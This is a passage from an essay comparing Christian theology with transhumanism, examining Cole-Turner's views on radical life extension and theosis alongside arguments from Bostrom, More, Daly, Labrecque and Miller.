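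The part about the material basis is not enough to mark the difference, because uploading, if it worked, would also preserve a person's identity on a changed material basis. The difference also depends on the rest of Cole-Turner's description, which the 2009 chapter expands. He denies there that Christianity promises eternal life without death, which he thinks would only prolong selfishness. He says Christianity offers life "not by making us immortal but by making us new", mainly through a renewed relationship with God. In his account, technology offers people what they want, while Christianity asks them to give it up, including life itself.

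Cole-Turner still finds "no essential conflict" between radical life extension and Christian life, because they offer different things. If Christians hope for a renewed relationship with God, a longer life cannot provide it but need not prevent it. Whether the two are compatible then depends on why someone wants to live longer. If the person wants to serve others or grow spiritually, Cole-Turner thinks the technology "might be an aid rather than a risk to a life of faith". Someone who only wants to preserve himself may get a "self-isolating eternity", which could turn out to be hell.

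This is sensible advice for an individual, but it is hard to apply to anyone else. Motives are usually mixed. A woman of eighty may want another fifty years because she looks after a disabled son and also because she is afraid to die. Her reasons may be different by the time she is a hundred and thirty. A government also cannot use the test to decide what research to fund. Bostrom could add that doctors do not ask cancer patients whether they want to live for unselfish reasons, and that nobody in his story asks whether the people on the train deserve to be rescued.

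Cole-Turner thinks the prospect of longer lives could be good for the churches. According to *more time to be wise* (2007), a post on a women's bioethics blog, he complained of "a lot of evasiveness about what immortality means" and expected competition from technology to force religious authorities to be clearer. He writes something similar in *New Book on "Transhumanism and Transcendence"* (2011), a blog post announcing his collection, where he asks who needs religion if it only promises what technology delivers. He answers that the important question is what form of life people hope for, not whether the technology works, and he worries that technology may teach them to settle for too little.

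### Daly's objection

Daly, who later wrote a chapter for that collection, thinks Cole-Turner has conceded too much. He argues that for Christians, Jesus shows what it is to be human, and Jesus lived in a finite body and died. His life therefore affirms the goodness of having a body and "the finitude this entails". Jesus defeated death by dying, and rose bodily so that others might too. Daly concludes that it is misguided to use technology to escape our limits in time by slowing ageing itself.

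He supports this with the theologian Karl Barth, who called life a loan from God and objected to any ethics that made it an absolute lord. Daly applies this objection to Bostrom's fable, suggesting that Bostrom may have killed the tyrant death and put life in its place. Daly does not object to medicine, and he thinks Christians should fight disease as Jesus did.

Cole-Turner can fairly answer some of this from his own premises. A person who ages slowly still has a body and can still die, so slowing ageing is not an escape from the body or from death. Jesus died young, and no Christian thinks it wrong to live to ninety. If his lifespan does not set the limit, it is hard to see how his mortality could rule out living to a hundred and fifty. Wanting never to die would be different, since Cole-Turner agrees with Daly that eternal life comes through death. Cole-Turner could also ask why Daly allows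 doctors to treat the diseases of old age but not their common cause. Daly could reply that the difference in scale is large. Leonard Hayflick, a biologist who spoke at the 2000 conference, estimated that curing every cause of death now listed on death certificates would add only about fifteen years.

The harder part of Daly's objection is his claim that finitude is good. Cole-Turner's argument works only if ageing belongs to the disorder in creation. In the 2006 paper he describes death as "an intrusion that disrupts the original divine plan", which is how many Christians have read Genesis. But he also accepts evolution, and animals were ageing and dying long before there were people, so he would have to explain in what sense death intruded. One possible answer is in *The New Genesis*, where he says that the world is not yet what God intends. On that view, death belongs to an unfinished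 creation, and he need not claim that there was ever a world without it.

Several recent theologians side with Daly. In Christianity Today's *Can Anti-Aging Treatments Offer Abundant Life?*, Richard Middleton and Ephraim Radner argue that God created humans mortal. Radner thinks that wisdom comes from honouring the stages of life, including ageing, and that longer lives are "at best a secondary" goal in a world where people still kill each other. Both men agree with Cole-Turner that abundant life does not mean more years, but they reject his premise that mortality is something to be put right. In *The Ethics of Radical Life Extension* (2021), Haker, Schweiker and two colleagues write from Catholic, Protestant, Orthodox and global-ethic standpoints, and all four have serious concerns about radical life extension. Cole-Turner's view that there is "no essential conflict" looks like a minority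 opinion, at least in tone.

### A Catholic reading

Labrecque reads the 2009 chapter as a cautious approval, "not a glowing recommendation", and asks how far Catholics could accept it. When he wrote in 2010, the Catholic Church had made no ruling on radical life extension, so he drew on its related teachings. Thomas Aquinas held that every creature rightly seeks to preserve itself. A longer life extends that good, and a person can spend it in charity and grow wiser, so Labrecque considers the idea negotiable. But he expects the Church to forbid it if it requires illicit biological material or changes to genes that children would inherit, or if the motive is eugenic. His condition about inherited genes is much stricter than anything in Cole-Turner's argument.

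He also has a more basic worry, that a longer life postpones perfect happiness, which for Catholics is communion with God after death. The philosopher Eleonore Stump told the 2000 conference that medieval Christians would have found our efforts to postpone death "a perplexing stupidity" for this reason. But the same argument would count against antibiotics, which also postpone communion with God. Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who campaigns against ageing, has pointed out that believers think God disapproves of hastening death, however good the afterlife may be. Paul faced the same dilemma in his letter to the Philippians, where he says that dying would be a gain but decides that he had better stay alive because they need him. His reason is very close to Cole-Turner's "longing to serve".

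Labrecque is less hopeful than Cole-Turner about what people would do with the extra time. He notes that the long-lived early generations in Genesis did not become virtuous. Cain murders his brother, Lamech boasts of killing a young man, and God finally sends the flood. According to Pew Research Center, Pope Benedict XVI had a related concern that much longer lives might take away some of life's richest experiences, including the search for the transcendent.

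Labrecque also asks how people who had stopped ageing would die once they were tired of living, given that the Church forbids euthanasia. Most would presumably die in accidents or by violence. Catholics have traditionally prayed in a litany to be spared such a sudden and unprepared death. Joseph Ratzinger, the future Benedict XVI, remarked that modern unbelievers would pray for one instead. A cure for ageing might give them that kind of death, but much later in life.

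### Where the two hopes part

*The Desire to Upload* (Villegas, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at Boston University, analyses transhumanist arguments for life extension and immortality from a theological standpoint. Its readers included Cole-Turner and the transhumanist sociologist Hughes, though approving it did not commit either of them to its conclusions.

Cole-Turner and Bostrom disagree more about God than about longevity. Bostrom could accept most of Cole-Turner's reasons for slowing ageing if they were restated without God, and Cole-Turner could support the same laboratories. But a cure for ageing, which Bostrom's fable depicts as a missile that kills a dragon, would help only people who are still alive when it is ready. Those who had already died would stay dead, except perhaps the few whose bodies Alcor and similar organisations have preserved. Christians hope that all of the dead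 will be resurrected too, which no medical research could bring about.

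## What should humanity become? Posthuman futures and theosis

Someone who lived for five hundred years might not stay human in any ordinary sense, and many transhumanists hope they wouldn't. Cole-Turner also hopes for a transformed humanity, and he wants to know what transhumanists think people should become.

### An unfinished species

Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, describes human nature as a work in progress, "a half-baked beginning". His case for going further starts from the limits of human understanding. Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions or philosophy, and he sees no reason to think human brains are free of similar limits. The ways of living and thinking open to us may be a tiny part of what physics allows, and some of those beyond our reach may be extremely valuable. He wonders what Beethoven or Goethe would be like today if they had stayed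 alive and healthy. They might be "rigid old grumps", or they might have kept maturing, and he thinks the second possibility gives us a reason to find out.

Bostrom uses a theory from the philosopher David Lewis to address the oddity of wanting something that nobody can yet imagine. Lewis held that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly and had thought about it as clearly as possible. On this theory, a posthuman experience could already be a value for people who have never heard of it.

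In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More appeals to Darwin and regards human nature as "just one point along an evolutionary pathway", to which we owe no loyalty. In his view, if people changed themselves enough, the word "human" would no longer describe them. In his *Letter to Mother Nature*, he thanks nature for the results so far and proposes seven amendments to the human constitution. Mercer and Trothen (2020) recommend the letter to students in *Transhumanism, the Posthuman, and the Religions*.

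One difficulty Bostrom sees is that a posthuman might differ so much from the person who set out to become one that the original person would no longer exist. He points out that theologians have the same problem with souls in heaven. He thinks gradual additions are fairly safe, since an education can transform someone's mind and we still consider them the same person.

### Becoming gods

In the 2008 conference paper *Technology and Eschatology*, Cole-Turner compares transhumanist hopes with theosis. He begins with Irenaeus, a second-century bishop of Lyon. Genesis says that God made humanity in his image, and Irenaeus applied this to the species as a whole, not to individuals or to a faculty such as reason. He thought the first humans were immature, almost adolescent, which reminded Cole-Turner of Bostrom's idea of humanity as a half-baked beginning. For Irenaeus, Christ is the complete image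 of God, and humanity reaches its destiny by sharing in his risen life. Salvation is therefore "a process by which humans become gods", though God begins and finishes it. In this process, people lose what separates them from God, above all their mortality.

Cole-Turner takes a theory of persons from Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop. Gregory held that Father, Son and Holy Spirit are three persons who share one divine being, and that human persons likewise share one humanity rather than existing as separate beings. Their relationships distinguish them from one another. Cole-Turner thinks modern Western Christians have largely forgotten this and become nearly as individualistic as modern philosophers. If Gregory was right, a person who enhances himself in private is also altering the humanity he shares with others.

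In Genesis, God dresses Adam and Eve in animal skins after they disobey him, and Gregory took the skins to stand for mortality and an animal way of life. On this reading, they also stand for farming, the sciences, the arts and politics, because God gave people hunger and disease together with the skills to relieve them. Technology is then a divine gift suited to a damaged condition, which is a better argument for medicine than for becoming posthuman. Cole-Turner notes that Gregory never settled whether the fall changed human nature or only covered it up. A Christian transhumanist would prefer the first answer, because then redemption could mean remaking people.

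Augustine, the most influential theologian of the Western churches, agreed that people are a mystery to themselves, but he attributed much of this to self-deception. He held that grace gradually reunites the divided self, finishing at the resurrection. Western Christians after him mostly took being godlike to mean being holy, through obedience to God's will. Cole-Turner calls the contrast with the East a matter of tendencies. Still, a drug that made people cleverer would do nothing for godlikeness as Augustine understood it, while it looks more relevant to the Eastern hope, in which human nature itself changes.

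### Does the project have a goal?

Cole-Turner's main criticism is that transhumanists commit to a process of transformation without saying where it should end. He allows that the technologies are too new for anyone to predict their results. But he finds that transhumanists usually define an enhancement as whatever an individual wants and freely chooses, which gives people a way to decide but no goal. The definition works badly when parents choose for a child not yet conceived, who can't consent. And since most transhumanists, according to Hughes, believe the universe has no purpose, they can't look to it for a goal.

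Bostrom's list of values partly bears this out. His core value is the opportunity to explore the posthuman realm. He leaves the direction to individuals because they disagree about what would improve them, and because eugenicists and Soviet planners did so badly when they decided for everyone. But he doesn't think that whatever people choose is good for them, since on Lewis's theory they can be wrong about their own values. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, he accepts that some changes to human nature would be debasing, and adds, "Not all change is progress." So he has a standard, though it is hard to apply in advance. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, Vaccari (2019) argues that even this standard fails, because Bostrom needs a universal basis for judging what is valuable and can't supply one, which leaves posthumanity with "no moral force".

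Max More would readily admit that he has no final goal. He complains that critics who accuse transhumanists of seeking perfection can't have read them, and he coined the word "extropia" for a goal that keeps receding. One of his principles is "perpetual progress", meaning more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness without limit. That at least gives people a direction, which they can follow without planning to reach an endpoint.

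Scholars use the same phrase, "perpetual progress", for a doctrine of Gregory of Nyssa. *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress?* (2024), a physician's critique of Cole-Turner, explains the reasoning. God is infinite, so a creature who grows towards God can never finish, and perfection for a creature consists in continuing to grow. According to the same article, Cole-Turner used this doctrine in a 2022 chapter to argue that theology's contribution to the debate about the goal of enhancement is to say that no such goal exists. This comes close to withdrawing his earlier criticism of Bostrom and More for leaving human perfection undefined, because it implies that Christians can't define it either.

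Part of the criticism still holds, because Gregory did say what people grow towards. They grow in love and virtue by coming closer to God, while More's transhumanists have nobody to come closer to. But More could reply that wisdom is worth having for its own sake, and a reader who doesn't already believe in God has little reason to disagree.

### Two gods or one?

In the last part of the 2008 paper, Cole-Turner considers two opposite reactions to the comparison. The Orthodox theologian David B. Hart agrees that Christians should want to become gods, but insists that transhumanists have different gods in mind. His main concern is for people alive now. He says that divine glory is already hidden in everyone, including those whom eugenicists called "defectives", so nobody may sacrifice them to a future race. The Mormon Transhumanist Association counts technology among the means God has provided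 for exalting people and even for resurrecting them. This argument is easier for its members to make, since Mormons already teach that humans can become gods in a much stronger sense than other Christians accept.

Cole-Turner thinks Hart overstates the conflict and expects the Mormon view to remain a minority one. He suggests that Christianity may have a legitimate "transhumanist wing", whose members believe that humanity is on a path of transformation. He doubts that this path will lead to ageless, all-knowing descendants, but he is almost sure that people will go some way along it.

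He ends with the bolder claim that if technology makes people divine in any sense, then God "equally with technology itself" is the cause, and God changes too. He argues that a new creative power is emerging, and that for monotheists "creative power can only be one". But monotheists, who believe that all power comes from God, have never concluded that every use of it serves God. Nerve gas and penicillin were both new once, and the paper offers no test for telling which inventions serve God.

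### Dante's word

Cole-Turner published two articles in 2015 under the title *Going beyond the Human*. In one of them, he calls transhumanism a Christian concept and says that transhumanists secularized theosis by adding evolution and technological progress. He wants Christians to "critically re-take ownership" of the idea.

Cole-Turner starts with Dante's verb *trasumanar*, which means to go beyond the human. Near the beginning of the *Paradiso*, Dante gazes at Beatrice, his guide to heaven, and feels himself changing. He says that words can't express this experience, so he offers the example of Glaucus, a fisherman in Ovid who ate a herb and became a sea god. A modern transhumanist might like the fact that a drug changed Glaucus, but Dante adds that only grace can give anyone the real experience. Cole-Turner finds the same idea in the First Letter of John, which says that God has not yet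 revealed what we will be, only that we will be like Christ.

The word "transhumanism" is weak evidence that the movement grew out of Christianity. More knows Dante's line and calls its meaning religious, but he says that modern transhumanists coined their term independently and learned only years later that Huxley had used it. If he is right, the word did not pass down from Dante to More. The idea could still have reached transhumanists without the word, and Fedorov is a better candidate for its source than Dante. More lists Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox philosopher who wanted scientists to resurrect everyone who had ever died, among the precursors of transhumanism. Fedorov's church had never stopped teaching theosis, but his influence on later transhumanists is still unproven.

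Cole-Turner also argues, without relying on etymology, that "a humanity that cannot be changed cannot be redeemed". The Christian Transhumanist Association quotes his surprise that Christians have come to think of humanity as "a fixed species with a static nature", when the Bible is full of people being changed. In remarks accompanying his podcast with Redding, he pairs therapy with redemption, which restores people to what they should have been, and enhancement with glorification, which raises them higher. A Christian who hopes for glorification therefore can't object to enhancement just because it exceeds what is normal.

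But it doesn't follow that people may glorify themselves. In the second of the 2015 articles, asked whether Christians can accept transhumanism, Cole-Turner answers, "No, at least not in its usual form." Transhumanists think technology will cause the transformation, while Christians think grace will. He says God works through technology and people may contribute, "but it is always God's doing". This is a considerable retreat from his position in 2008, when he made God and technology equal causes, and it brings him closer to Irenaeus.

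### Enhancement as service

A year later, in *Eschatology and the Technologies of Human Enhancement*, Cole-Turner (2016) argued that people may soon be able to raise their intelligence, extend their lives or even create a new human species. He wants theologians who write about the last things to take this into account when they speak of God's promise to unite all things in Christ. A new species would raise an awkward question for them, because Christians believe that God became human, and its members might not be human. The podcast discusses whether anyone could engineer a being outside the scope of the incarnation. Cole-Turner answers that God's plan includes whatever we become, but this does not help anyone decide whether to create a new species.

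He gave more practical advice in a summer 2016 lecture at the Chautauqua Institution, a centre for religion, education and the arts in New York State. The Chautauquan Daily's *Rev. Ron Cole-Turner Cites Chautauqua as an Example of Transhumanistic Pursuits* reports that he told his audience they had no right to dislike transhumanism, since "This whole place is about human enhancement." He talked about students who take Adderall to concentrate, and about pastors tempted to replace marriage counselling with a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone that promotes trust. He thought that people would still need to make an effort, since an athlete who takes a pill still has to go to the gym, and that no pill could give them wisdom.

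He proposed three principles:

1. Be cautious about new technology but don't fear it, because whatever guided humanity through seven million years of evolution will go on guiding us.
2. Don't leave science to the scientists. Religion and the humanities should help to decide its direction.
3. Don't use enhancement to enlarge your own ego.

The first is not very reassuring, as every other human species that evolved in those seven million years is extinct. The third matters most to him. He said that if he used these technologies at all, it must be "to give, to serve, to love", and that he is most fully alive when he seeks the good of others. This is the test that was missing in 2008, at least for people deciding about themselves. He later made it part of theosis. Cole-Turner (2018), in *"Theosis" and Human Enhancement*, warns that the everyday use of enhancements may distort what Christians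 expect theosis to be. *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress?* sums up his view at that time as "theosis is kenosis", where kenosis is the Greek word for Christ's self-emptying.

Two of the authorities Cole-Turner cited at Chautauqua fit this rule poorly. Psalm 82 tells its hearers "you are gods", but the next verse says they will die like mortals. The Italian Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola imagined God telling Adam that he had no fixed nature and could shape himself as he pleased. Cole-Turner called this "Christian transhumanism". Max More quotes the same speech and thinks it sounds closer to transhumanism than to religion. Pico does rank the options, from brutish to divine, but his Adam chooses freely among them. Cole-Turner had found free choice an inadequate answer when transhumanists gave it.

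### Gift or achievement

Waters, who sees transhumanism as a rival to Christianity, describes the posthuman ideal as a being without limits, "genuinely free to will what it and its world shall be". Cole-Turner need not defend that ideal, since he also thinks a self that only expands itself has gone wrong. He can reply that many transhumanists don't hold it. Bostrom thinks some limits may be impossible to overcome. Max More expects posthumans to face danger and conflict, and he denies hating the body, which he considers a marvellous but flawed piece of engineering.

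Cannon (2026), in *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism*, answers an article in the Christian magazine *Comment* that portrayed transhumanism as a desire to escape our dependence as creatures. Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, calls this a caricature and defines transhumanism as the ethical use of technology to enhance human abilities. However, that definition is so broad that it would include fitting glasses, and it doesn't address the more ambitious hopes that worry Waters.

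Ted Peters, who wrote a chapter for Cole-Turner's 2011 collection, is friendlier. In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024), he prefers the name "transhumanist Christianity" because it keeps Christianity as the noun. He believes the final future is God's gift and that technical progress cannot lead to it. He considers technology "Only a tool" and argues that knowledge doesn't cure sin, so cleverer people may do more damage. If they also stopped dying, their estrangement from God would become permanent, which he calls an "unredeemed immortality". An article from CBMW (2025), an American evangelical organisation, draws a similar contrast between grace and human ingenuity, and adds that suffering can bring people closer to God.

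Cole-Turner's best reply is in the 2022 chapter, which Peters summarizes. He argues that Christians never limit their hope to what creation can produce by itself, but that God's grace always reaches them through created things, so it is a mistake to separate nature from grace too sharply. A patient can thank God for a recovery without denying that a surgeon operated. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a human achievement can't also be a gift. It doesn't remove the problem of sin, and Cole-Turner doesn't say it does. The word "always" is also hard to defend, because Christians believe that God created the world from nothing and raised Jesus without human help, and the final transformation may be more like those events than like surgery.

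*The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress?* makes a more personal objection. The author's sister had leukaemia, and after a bone marrow transplant her doctors could find no cancer cells. Then a liver biopsy caused complications and her lungs failed. The liver specialist refused to speak to the family because he dealt only with livers, and she died soon afterwards. The author saw medical progress and moral regress in the same hospital, and blames a change in the meaning of progress. For Gregory it meant mastering one's passions, but since Francis Bacon it has meant mastering nature, and transhumanists have inherited Bacon's meaning. The story is a fair warning about what technical skill leaves out. But the family wanted the specialist to keep his expertise and also care about more than livers, which is consistent with Cole-Turner's rule of service.

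### Human rights and a changeable nature

Conservative critics object to the claim that human nature can change at all. Alex Carr, reviewing the 2011 collection for CBMW, praises the contributors for making the effort to understand transhumanists. But he complains that they rely on Genesis when they discuss the image of God, then let redemption override creation when they want to permit enhancement. Cole-Turner could answer that something similar appears in Irenaeus, who thought the image begun in Adam was complete only in Christ.

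Miller argues in *Can Christian Ethics Save Transhumanism?* that because only humans have human rights, people need a fixed definition of "human" to defend them. If human nature can change, he says, nobody has such a definition, and appealing to human rights to stop a cruel experiment is only appealing to current opinion. Miller (2024) repeats the argument at greater length in *Christian Transhumanism and the Loss of Human Personhood*.

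In both articles Miller quotes More's passage about the evolutionary pathway to explain what Cole-Turner believes. This pairing is Miller's own, and it is misleading. More wants people to reshape their nature in whatever ways they think valuable, while Cole-Turner says that sin and grace reshape it and that God has promised the outcome. Miller also says Cole-Turner teaches that technology saves the species, although in 2015 Cole-Turner named grace as the cause. And Miller describes the 2011 collection as the work of Christian transhumanists, a label that does not fit Waters.

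The argument has a gap, because Christians expect the resurrection to change everyone but don't suppose that the risen will lose their dignity. If a person's worth depends on a relationship with God, as Gregory's account allows, it can survive a change of nature. Miller's worry applies better to More, who would give similar moral status to beings with similar levels of intelligence, feeling and personhood, whatever their species. That would protect a posthuman, but it is less clear whether it would protect a newborn or someone with severe dementia.

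Miller does find one damaging sentence. In 2015 Cole-Turner wrote that neither the individual nor "even the human species" has "lasting cosmic significance". He suggested that what matters is that the cosmos has become conscious of itself in our evolutionary line. If that were all that mattered, other conscious beings could replace us without much loss. Hart would be appalled by this idea. Bostrom, a secular philosopher, also rejects it, and here he shows more concern for the individual than Cole-Turner, a theologian, does. Bostrom says it would be wrong to kill everyone painlessly and substitute six billion similar people. For the same reason, he wants people now alive to have the chance to become posthuman, rather than be replaced by posthumans.
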